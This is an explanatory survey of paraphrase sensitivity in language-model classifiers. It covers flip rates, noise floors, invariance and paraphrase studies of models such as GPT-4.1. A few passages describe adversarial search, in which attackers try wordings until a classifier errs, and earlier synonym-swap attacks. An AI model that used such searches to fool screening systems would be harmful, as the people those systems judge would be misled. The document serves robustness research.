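# Why language-model classifiers change their decisions when text is reworded, and whether this can be fixed

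## What does it mean for a rewording to flip a decision?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, injury or no injury, shortlist or reject. Many classifiers are now language models, which are neural networks that learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A known weakness of these classifiers is that they can change their decision when the same content is reworded. This change is called a flip. For example, a screening model might shortlist an applicant who writes "managed six people" but reject the same applicant for writing "led a team of six". To count flips, a researcher must first decide what counts as the same content and find out how much the answers vary when the text is unchanged.

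### How a language model classifies a text

A developer can turn a language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it (training it further on labelled examples) with a classification layer on top, or by prompting it for a label or a score. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) built both kinds to sort patents. In the version with a classification layer, the language model reads the patent and produces a long list of numbers at the last token (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). The added layer multiplies this list by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class, giving one score per class. When each patent belongs to a single class, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the prompted version, the model receives an instruction to choose exactly one label, a list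 of labels marked A, B, C and so on, and the patent text, and it writes out its choice. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained this version on labelled patents too, but a prompt can also work without this training, which is much of its appeal.

Software can get a decision from a prompted model without having it write anything, by reading the probability the model gives to each label as the next token (Delaunay, 2026). Delaunay's paper, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audits a newer kind of classifier, the typed decision model, which takes a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for every answer in a single pass. TypeSafe AI introduced the format with its model Jev, and OpenAI released a similar service for general use in October 2026 (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Typed decision models work differently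 from chatbots, but they belong with the prompted classifiers here because someone still has to put the question and the options into words.

Prompting has not made fine-tuning obsolete. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) took 24 published papers and replaced each one's prediction method with Jev, given a prompt and no training labels. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's labelled data. Prompted classifiers also have more that can be reworded, because their decisions depend on how the instruction is phrased as well as on the input text. A fine-tuned classifier with its own layer carries the task in its weights, so it needs no instruction and only its input text can vary.

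Both kinds usually produce a number and then convert it into a decision. With two classes, the program outputs "shortlist" if the score s(x) of a text x is at least a threshold t, and "reject" otherwise. The default is often t = 0.50, which can be a poor choice. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores every faulty conversation log at 0.40 and every sound one at 0.10. A threshold of 0.50 would miss every fault, although 0.30 would separate the two groups perfectly. With more than two classes, the program normally chooses the class with the highest probability.

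An item's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. Suppose that a screen shortlists applicants who score 0.50 or above, and that a rewording lowers every score by 0.05. An applicant at 0.90 falls to 0.85 and stays on the shortlist, while an applicant at 0.53 falls to 0.48 and is dropped. Both scores changed by the same amount, but a count of changed decisions includes only the second. For this reason, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, defines a measure of the average change in margin alongside its flip rates. Probabilities near 0 or 1 can also hide changes in the evidence for an answer. In an illustration by Delaunay, removing one of two redundant cues lowers that evidence from 4.5 to 2.8 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), but the probability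 falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

### What counts as a rewording

A meaning-preserving rewording changes words, order or layout but no fact relevant to the decision. Which facts are relevant depends on the decision. For most jobs, "managed six people" and "led a team of six" state the same fact, whereas "helped to lead a team" states a weaker one. If the vacancy is for a copy editor, though, clumsy phrasing is itself evidence, and a polished rewrite may rightly change the outcome. Some rewrites in research data don't meet this definition. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), which tested questions about chest X-rays, ten of one model's 114 flips came from rewrites that changed the task or reversed the question's meaning. Leaving those rewrites out barely changed the results.

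The wording can vary in the instruction, in the item to be judged, and in the text around them. The instruction includes the question, the descriptions of the allowed answers, and the order in which those answers are listed. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) phrased one rule for prioritising support tickets in several ordinary ways, and Jev's accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the worst phrasing and the best. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that when the open model Qwen3-8B sorted requests into 20 categories, shuffling the list changed 17% of its answers, compared with 5% for questions with two options.

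The item varies when an applicant or a customer uses a synonym, reorders sentences, capitalizes irregularly or makes a typing error. The surrounding text, which is easier to overlook, may include retrieved passages, a record of earlier interactions, or other questions. *SO-Arena* (2026) lists the first two as information that a decision model can receive. Delaunay found that asking some models two questions in one request can produce different answers than asking each question alone, even though the wording of the item and both questions is unchanged.

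How much trouble a rewording is likely to cause depends partly on why it was made. Ordinary variation arises when two honest applicants describe the same job in their own ways, or two developers word the same instruction differently, without trying to influence the classifier. Strategic rewriting is meant to influence it. For example, an applicant who copies phrases from the job advertisement is guessing which wording will help them pass the screen, usually with one attempt and little feedback. In a deliberate search, a person or a program tries one wording after another, checks the output each time, and keeps the changes that move the classifier towards a mistake. A successful search produces an adversarial example, which Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, define as an input that an attacker designed to cause an error. They distinguish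 white-box attackers, who can inspect the model's internal numbers, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

A search can find wordings that ordinary writers would almost never produce, so a good result on everyday paraphrases is little evidence of what an attacker could do. Sharma and colleagues summarise accuracy over "friendly" wordings by its median and range, and list each deliberately misleading wording separately.

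A model can give different answers to the same prompt on repeated runs, often because the software picks each token partly by chance. This random variation is separate from the effect of rewording. A hosted model can also change between versions. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports a rerun of Jev on 2,783 cases, five days after the main run, in which 96.3% of the decisions matched. About a hundred decisions changed with no rewording. The noise floor is the amount of apparent change that random sampling alone produces, and a flip rate means little until a researcher has compared it with repeated runs of the identical input. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions always gives the same decision when an identical request is repeated, but can give a different one when the options are reordered, so chance cannot explain those flips.

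### Measuring stability

The property that a stable classifier should have is invariance. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as

f(g(x)) = f(x).

Here x is the input, f is the classifier's decision, and g is a change to the input. For rewording, the equation must hold for every x and every permitted rewording g. The choice of which rewordings to permit matters more than the equation itself. If the permitted set contains only a few synonym swaps, a classifier can satisfy the condition and still flip when someone reorders two sentences. If the set is too broad, it includes changes that should alter the answer. For example, changing "Is this applicant qualified?" to "Is this applicant unqualified?" should turn a yes into a no. Pres and colleagues use a separate term, equivariance, for cases in which a change to the input should produce a corresponding change in the output.

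The flip rate is the share of compared decisions that change under rewording. Suppose a screen passes 400 of 1,000 applicants. Someone rewords every application without changing its meaning and runs the screen again. Sixty applicants who had passed now fail, and sixty who had failed now pass.

| | Pass after rewording | Fail after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 340 | 60 | 400 |
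| Failed before | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is 40% both times, so an employer who watched only that figure would not notice any change. But 120 of the 1,000 decisions changed, a flip rate of 12%, and 15% of the original shortlist lost their places. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that a steady accuracy figure can also hide the loss of correct decisions, and that substantially more initially correct decisions became wrong when the options were reordered than when the request was repeated.

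A flip rate does not show whether decisions got better or worse, because it counts a corrected mistake and a right answer made wrong alike. Huang and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* about models that change an answer when a user objects. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separately reports the share of correct answers that become wrong under paraphrasing and the share of wrong answers that become right.

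Two studies can also use "flip rate" for different quantities. Suppose a researcher writes four paraphrases of a question and one of them changes the answer. The flip rate is 25% if the researcher counts pairs of original and paraphrase, but 100% if they count questions with at least one flip. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA* defines both versions, while *PSF-Med* (2026), another study of medical image models, uses the count by questions as its main measure. Adding paraphrases can raise the rate by questions but never lower it. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer, ten of them would flip 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of the questions at least once. Real paraphrases are not independent, but the direction of the effect is the same.

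The usual measure for deliberate search is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified items for which the search finds a version that the classifier gets wrong. Worst-case accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right under every wording tried. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 items, and a search finds wordings that it gets wrong for 360 of those 900, the attack success rate is 40% and the worst-case accuracy is 54%. Both numbers depend on how thorough the search was. More attempts can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so a measured value is an upper limit on the true one.

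With only two classes, flips limit worst-case accuracy. If an applicant passes under one wording and fails under another, one of the two decisions must be wrong. The screen in the example can therefore be right under both wordings for at most 88% of applicants.

A classifier that rarely flips can still be inaccurate. One that always outputs "reject" never flips, so it satisfies f(g(x)) = f(x) for every g, but it is useless. Pres and colleagues guard against such solutions by combining the consistency goal with an ordinary training goal, such as matching the correct labels. A classifier can also be accurate on one wording and still flip often. In *Predictive Entropy*, one model reached 78.7% accuracy on a set of X-ray questions, although rephrasing flipped 74% of its predictions.

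### From synonym swaps to prompts

Attacks on text classifiers are older than language models. Xu and colleagues list studies of simple statistical classifiers from 2004, a spam filter from 2010, and work from 2017 in which typing errors fooled neural networks. Between about 2018 and 2020, researchers automated the search for synonyms. Alzantot and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm to generate candidate sentences, keeping the synonym swaps that moved the classifier furthest towards a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranked the words of a text by their influence on the decision and replaced the most influential ones first. Classifiers in those years were mostly fine-tuned, so researchers naturally reworded the item being classified. They also began to look at the instruction from 2021, when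 two methods, PET and LM-BFF, turned fill-in-the-blank prompts into classifiers with only a few labelled examples. In the same year Zhao and colleagues, in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the format of the prompt and the order of its examples.

### Patches and fixes

A remedy for flips is a patch if it reduces failures on the kinds of rewording it was built from, and a fix if it also works on rewordings nobody tried beforehand, including ones found by deliberate search. If a classifier trained on thousands of synonym swaps resists new synonym swaps, that is evidence of a patch. To show a fix, the developer would need to test other kinds of rewording, such as reordered sentences or a new style, and let someone search for failures in the finished model. Adversarial training, which adds failures found by a search to the training data with correct labels,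 can be either, depending on how the trained classifier performs in such tests.

A fix can fully prevent one kind of change from affecting a decision without protecting against others. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* notes that the code released with Clef, a typed decision model from Cloudflare, sorts the answer options before the model reads them. Shuffling the options therefore cannot change Clef's decision, but sorting does not protect against rewording an option.

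## How often do current models change their answer when only the wording changes?

Rewording a question changes some of a language model's answers, and the share that change varies widely between models, tasks and kinds of rewording. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, paraphrasing changed the usual result on about 3% of school maths problems and 14% of hard factual questions. Accuracy over a whole test normally changes less, because some answers get worse while others get better. Most of the evidence comes from question-answering tests rather than from spam filters or CV screens. Multiple-choice questions are classification tasks, but questions with free-form answers are less like classification.

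### Changing the words or the grammar

A paraphrase usually changes both vocabulary and grammar, so when the answer flips, we can't tell which change caused it. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They tested 23 models, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in subjects from the humanities to the sciences. In SQuAD, the model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA consists of open questions about medical cases, and another language model marks the answers against clinical guidelines. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to zero.

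To change the vocabulary, the researchers told the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to replace words with suitable synonyms, keep the meaning and the technical terms, and list every swap. In the SQuAD passages, it also had to leave the answer unchanged. To change the grammar, they first ran a parser, a program that identifies the subject, objects and clauses of a sentence. Fixed rules then determined which rearrangements were possible, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, or "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him". The software picked one at random if there were several, and the Llama model then rewrote the sentence. In one MMLU question, "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" became "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?"

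| Benchmark and score | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from new grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the correct answer | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, marks out of 50 | 1.25 marks | 0.54 marks |

Synonyms lowered accuracy more on all three benchmarks, and almost five times as much on MMLU. These figures are net changes, so they give only a minimum for the number of flips. If accuracy falls by 7.72 points, at least 7.72% of the answers went from right to wrong, and the share is higher if any went from wrong to right.

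The MMLU loss probably overstates the effect of wording, because some of the synonyms changed the content. One question was about which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The synonym step changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew the theory could fail to recognise the new version. Such changes may also help explain why synonyms lowered scores much less on SQuAD, where the instructions protected the answer. The grammar changes kept the original words, so the smaller losses in the right-hand column are less open to this objection.

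Rewording also changed how the models ranked. Kostić and colleagues compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical. On MMLU, tau was 0.98 after synonym changes and 0.99 after grammar changes. It was lower on SQuAD (0.93 and 0.87) and AMEGA (0.89 and 0.87). The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs swapped. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth after synonym changes, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from fourteenth to ninth after grammar changes. Scores fell most on MMLU, but its ranking barely changed because most models lost a similar amount.

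Larger models were not reliably more stable. They tended to lose more from synonyms on MMLU (the correlation between loss and the logarithm of model size was 0.84) but less on SQuAD and AMEGA (−0.47 and −0.67). The MMLU result probably reflects the smallest models, which had few correct answers to lose. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, started at 25.7% and lost only 0.9 points. Every model that started above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost slightly more than the 235-billion-parameter version.

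### How many individual answers change

*Same Question, Different Answers* counts how many individual answers changed when questions were reworded, which changes in average accuracy can't show. It covers 13 models on four tests: GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH-500 (harder maths), and TruthfulQA and SimpleQA (factual questions). GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, then checked that each asked for exactly the same information. A second program kept a paraphrase only if it and the original question implied each other. The researchers also discarded near-copies and used settings that removed random variation from the answers.

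The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. The last column shows how often the result on the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings.

| Test | Right on original wording | Average over all wordings | Right on every wording | Usual result differs from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 4.9% |
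| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 13.9% |

Rewording SimpleQA questions changed GPT-4.1's result on 13.9% of them, but barely affected its overall score. Scoring its most common result across wordings instead of its original answers made a difference of only 0.1 points, because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Paraphrasing made 11.3% of the originally correct answers wrong (about 4.3% of all questions) and corrected 7.2% of the answers that had not been right (about 4.4% of all questions). The remaining changes were between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer, which the study counts as different results.

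GPT-4.1's score on GSM8K fell from 94% to 70% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered all of its paraphrases correctly. Questions had about eight paraphrases on average, and a single faulty one could make a question fail. When people checked a sample of the GSM8K paraphrases, they agreed with the automatic check 92.4% of the time. If the other 7.6% were faulty and spread at random, about 47% of questions with eight paraphrases (1 − 0.924^8) would contain at least one faulty version. A model might still answer many of those correctly, so this does not explain the whole fall, but it makes 70% a doubtful estimate of how often GPT-4.1 can cope with rewording that preserves a question's meaning.

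A stricter check supports this caution. The researchers repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which the usual result differed from the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the weaker LLaMA-3 8B, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Doubtful paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the flips in the two stronger models on this test, but for very few in the weaker one.

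Opinion questions have no correct answer, but a consistent model should still give the same reply to equivalent versions. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 such questions, each with five paraphrases. The models had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Neither", which makes this the closest of these studies to a classification task. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their majority answer for each group of paraphrases about 90% to 91% of the time, so roughly one answer in ten differed from the majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B were somewhat less consistent.

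A high consistency rate can be misleading if a model says "Yes" to almost everything. Suppose a model says "Yes" to 90% of questions and "No" to the rest, with no connection between its answers to an original and to its paraphrase. The two answers would still match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

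If the answers in this example matched 88% of the time, kappa would be only 0.33. The three most consistent models had kappas between 0.638 and 0.665, while LLaMA 3 70B had 0.312 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 0.307. Much of those two models' apparent consistency could therefore come from giving one answer most of the time.

Some of the paraphrases in this study are also loose. One question is whether higher education should be provided "at no cost to students", and a paraphrase of it is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could support free tuition without thinking the state should cover rent and food. Only one author checked the paraphrases, so some of the changes in the models' answers may be reasonable. The models are also old by current standards.

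*Same Question, Different Answers* also reports a drop for a somewhat newer model, GPT-OSS 20B, which solved 96.3% of the MATH-500 problems in their original wording but only 87.4% in every wording tested. The settings removed random variation, so this gap of about nine points comes from the rewording, including any errors in the paraphrases.

### Adding text that has nothing to do with the question

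The most detailed measurements on recent models come from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), which added meaningless text before a question and left the question unchanged. The results therefore don't measure how often paraphrasing changes an answer, but they do show how much a model's answers can depend on features of the prompt that should not matter. They are also relevant to classifiers that receive earlier messages or retrieved documents along with the item to be judged.

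The added text was about 10,000 tokens of invented words such as "grfogdm" and "zbhatdjq". Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four tests: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, seeing ten different blocks of invented words twice each. The models answered with some randomness, so a question's accuracy here means the share of its 20 answers that were right.

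For question i, write Δᵢ for its accuracy with the added text minus its accuracy without it. Zhang and colleagues define instability as the average size of this change, ignoring its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n.

On a two-question test, added text might lower accuracy on one question from 80% to 60% and raise it on the other from 40% to 60%. Average accuracy would stay at 60%, but instability would be 20%. The other measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lost the most. It separates harm from improvement, which instability combines.

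Both measures will be above zero even if the added text does nothing. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. Ignoring the direction of the change stops these differences from cancelling out, and picking the worst tenth selects the questions most affected by chance. To estimate this noise floor, Zhang and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect. They drew both the "before" and the "after" answers at random from the answers a model had given without added text, calculated the two measures, and repeated this 1,000 times. For each measure, they then subtracted the average simulated result from the observed result.

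The noise correction is large. For gpt-5.5 on GPQA, it lowered the observed instability from 9.5% to 4.9% and the observed worst-tail loss from 28.9% to 12.2%. A further check on the same model and test used half of the answers to find the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss, which came to 15.6% (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.4%). The loss is therefore not just a result of selecting unlucky questions, although its exact size is uncertain.

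The table shows each model's largest result on any of the four tests, so the figures in a row may come from different tests. The figures in the last two columns are corrected for noise.

| Model | Largest change in average accuracy | Highest instability | Highest worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 0.9 points | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 points | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.9 points | 5.6% | 22.7% |
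| Grok 4.20 | 1.1 points | 6.6% | 22.7% |
| gpt-5.4 | 2.1 points | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.9 points | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 8.5 points | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 3.6 points | 11.3% | 53.2% |

Average accuracy changed for some models. The 8.5-point change for gemini-3.1-flash-lite was an improvement on GPQA, and it accounts for much of that model's instability. Mistral-Large-3 mostly got worse, losing an average of 53.2 points on the tenth of GPQA questions where its accuracy fell most. Across the models, accuracy changed little on most questions, and the most improved and most damaged tenths together produced 88.3% of the total change.

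The damaged questions were mostly different for each model. Any two models' lists of the 50 worst-affected questions, out of 500 on MMLU-Pro, had about eight in common on average, compared with about five expected by chance. (Zhang and colleagues report this as an overlap of 0.09, against 0.05 for random lists.) Random error does not explain the mismatch, because each model's results were fairly repeatable. The changes measured in two halves of a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73. A developer therefore can't identify the fragile questions with one model and expect the list to apply to another.

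### Evidence of stability

Some comparisons find little effect from paraphrasing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, studied choices between helping a person or animal in little danger and saving an object at greater risk, such as a camera lying in seawater. In one experiment, they took 96 conversations per model in which the model had already assessed both risks correctly. They paraphrased those assessments and had the model answer the unchanged final question four times. Qwen3.5-27B chose the object 39.8% of the time with the original assessments and 38.8% with the paraphrases. The share fell further for dots3-note-prev, from 97.1% to 91.4%.

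Li and colleagues also built a test that reworded the whole prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models rejected any version that changed the meaning or the task, sounded unnatural or hardly differed from the original. This left 262 pairs, a rejection rate of 8% even though the instructions listed exactly what had to stay the same. The test compares how often a model chooses the person or animal under each wording. A steady rate is good evidence that paraphrasing does not push a model towards one choice, but weaker evidence that individual answers stay the same, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out.

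In the same study, some models often changed their answer even when the wording stayed the same. Without extra reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B switched between the two choices on 69% of the prompts when it answered each one four times, and MiniMax M3 switched on 75%. GPT-5.6 Sol switched on only 8%. A researcher who asked Qwen or MiniMax each version once would record many changes that the rewording did not cause.

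The strongest evidence for stability comes from maths. After the stricter check on paraphrases, GPT-4.1-mini's most common result differed from its original one on only about 1 in 74 GSM8K problems. When questions are well within a capable model's ability, ordinary paraphrasing can leave its answers almost unchanged, at least when it is judged by its most common answer rather than its worst.

### What separates stable answers from unstable ones

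Models differ widely in how often rewording changes their answers, and neither size nor general ability reliably predicts which will be stable. Within the Qwen3 family, *Same Question, Different Answers* found that larger models were more stable on maths. On GSM8K, the usual result differed from the original for 17.7% of questions with the 0.6-billion-parameter version and 4.1% with the 32-billion-parameter version. Further training can make a model less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared two open models with their base versions, which lacked the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They measured the probability of the correct option directly, so random sampling did not affect the results. The finished version of Gemma-4-12B was more accurate than its base version (78.5% against 58.5%), but its worst-tail loss was also higher (40.7% against 24.5%). Qwen3.5-9B also became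 less stable, with hardly any gain in accuracy.

Letting a model reason before it answers usually makes it less sensitive to rewording. When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail loss from 19.7% to 6.4%. For gpt-5.4, raising the reasoning effort from none to low removed most of the difference between it and gpt-5.5. Raising it from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail loss further. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made few calculation mistakes but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

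Reasoning helps less with factual recall. On SimpleQA, step-by-step prompting lowered gpt-4.1's worst-tail loss only from 11.8% to 7.6%. In the paraphrase study, turning on reasoning in the largest Qwen3 model reduced the share of changed results on TruthfulQA from 13.7% to 9.5%, but raised it on SimpleQA from 15.0% to 20.5%. This is probably because a model can check a calculation by redoing it, but more thinking does little to supply a fact it can't reliably recall. Many classifiers give a label without reasoning first, so the results without reasoning are more relevant to them.

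How difficult a question is for the particular model matters. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's answers tended to change more on questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong before anyone added text. The correlation was modest, at 0.21, and this uncertainty did not predict whether the change would be for better or worse. The same pattern would follow if the model had small margins on these questions. Zhang and colleagues also had three other models flag questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, but these flags did not predict which answers would change.

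This also means that a very hard test can make a model look stable. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0%, but it was right just 3.8% of the time, so its accuracy could not fall much. In the paraphrase study, Qwen-2.5 7B changed its usual result on only 1.8% of SimpleQA questions because it declined to answer about 97% of them. Instability can be largest on questions of medium difficulty.

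The type of change affects both how many answers change and which ones. Zhang and colleagues found measurable instability with only ten tokens of invented words. Longer blocks generally had a larger effect, but they did not simply increase the effect on the same questions. For gpt-5.4, the correlation between the changes caused by ten tokens and by 10,000 tokens was 0.08. When the researchers replaced the invented words with web pages, random tokens or earlier questions and answers, instability appeared every time. It was highest with the earlier questions and answers, which looked most like the task. The effects of the different texts on individual questions were only loosely related, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. A model that gives the same answer to a question after one harmless change can therefore still give a different answer after another.

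## Is the instability in the model or in the measurement?

Part of the instability in published results comes from how researchers measure it. A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because its form has changed, a supposed paraphrase can change the meaning of the question, and a model can give the same decision in a format that software can't read. Correcting for these problems makes average accuracy much steadier, but a substantial share of individual answers still changes.

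### Scoring that misreads correct answers

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of the reported sensitivity on two common scoring methods. The first, log-likelihood scoring, treats the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. Under one of the instructions they tested, the model must reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will give most of the probability to "I" as the first token. The letters A, B, C and D will each have a low probability, and the most probable of them may be a poor guide to the option the model would choose.

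Rigid answer matching compares the words of a written answer with the words of the correct answer. On a test of questions about stories, "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the correct answer is "50 years".

Hua and colleagues tested seven models: four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two small GPT models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three with written answers. Each benchmark had 12 templates, which are instructions with a gap for the question. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction and, on the multiple-choice tests, in how they labelled the options and what form of reply they requested. The questions stayed the same, so the results don't cover rewording of the item to be judged. The researchers scored the answers with the usual methods and with a model judge, a language model given the question, the correct answer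 and the reply, and asked whether the reply matches the correct answer.

The scoring method can greatly change how stable a model appears. For Gemma-2, an open model from Google, accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 28 percentage points across the templates under log-likelihood scoring. Under the model judge, it was half a percentage point. The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates under the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

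| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Even with the judge, the models' ranking on GPQA Diamond varied considerably. The measure of rank agreement is coarse with only four models, since swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Newer training doesn't explain the improvement, because the older Llama-2-7B's standard deviation also fell, from 0.14 to 0.02.

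On the multiple-choice tests, however, the comparison changes two things. The judge reads an answer that the model has written, while log-likelihood scoring uses probabilities from before the model writes anything. Letting the model write its answer may have helped as much as reading it leniently. If a program uses these probabilities to screen applicants, their instability makes its decisions unstable too, so the problem is not in the measurement.

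Poor prompts make the probabilities less reliable. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many earlier studies used prompts that neither described the task nor listed the labels. A model might receive only a film review, and the program would then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", both of which could be tiny. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across such minimal prompts, but only by 2% to 3% across prompts with clear instructions. Clear instructions helped less consistently in text classification, and on a set of news articles they sometimes lowered accuracy, mostly in models without assistant training. Using assistant-trained models and adding two labelled examples per class removed most of the sensitivity.

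Lenient scoring doesn't always require a model judge. On the maths benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were as steady as with the judge (0.96 for both). Judges can also be too generous. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model judge accepted too many multiple-choice answers, so the researchers went back to extracting the chosen letter with fixed rules, which failed to find a letter in only 1.5% of 345,600 responses.

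### What people found when they read the answers

Hua and colleagues also had people score a sample of the answers, which tests their argument directly. For each benchmark, three students read one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini for the others. The answers to 73% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond.

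The researchers take these results as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But 27% of the questions, and 48% on GPQA Diamond, had a right answer under one template and a wrong one under another. Rigid scoring can't explain this, because people read the answers. Random sampling is also an unlikely cause, because the models always chose the most probable token.

The disagreement is partly about how to measure instability. Any two templates usually gave the same result, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.67 and 0.79 on each benchmark. But a question counts as unstable if even one of its 12 results differs from the rest. Both descriptions are accurate, but the average agreement doesn't show how many questions depend on the template.

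Some of the 27% may not be due to wording. The students disagreed with each other more often on the story questions, and the MATH templates came with different worked examples as well as different instructions. The test also makes the models look more stable than they are, because it counts a switch from one wrong option to another as no change. Stability was highest on SimpleQA, at 88%, probably because GPT-4.1-mini gets so few of the questions right (15.7% in *Same Question, Different Answers*).

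That study, which reworded the questions themselves, also used lenient scoring. Four models graded the factual answers, and the researchers kept a grade only if at least three agreed. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, rewording still changed the usual result on 23.1% of the TruthfulQA questions, while accuracy stayed at 16.9%.

### Why a steady average can hide unstable answers

If many answers changed independently of each other, we would expect accuracy to have a small standard deviation across templates. Suppose a model's results on 860 of 1,000 questions never change, and each of the other 140 has a 50% chance of being right under any given template. The number of right answers among those 140 would have a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 5.9, so accuracy on the whole test would have a standard deviation of about 0.006. This is close to the 0.005 measured for Gemma-2 on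 ARC-Challenge, where 14% of the sampled questions were unstable.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two kinds of variation mathematically. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which a model answers question i correctly. The total variance of its results is then

variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

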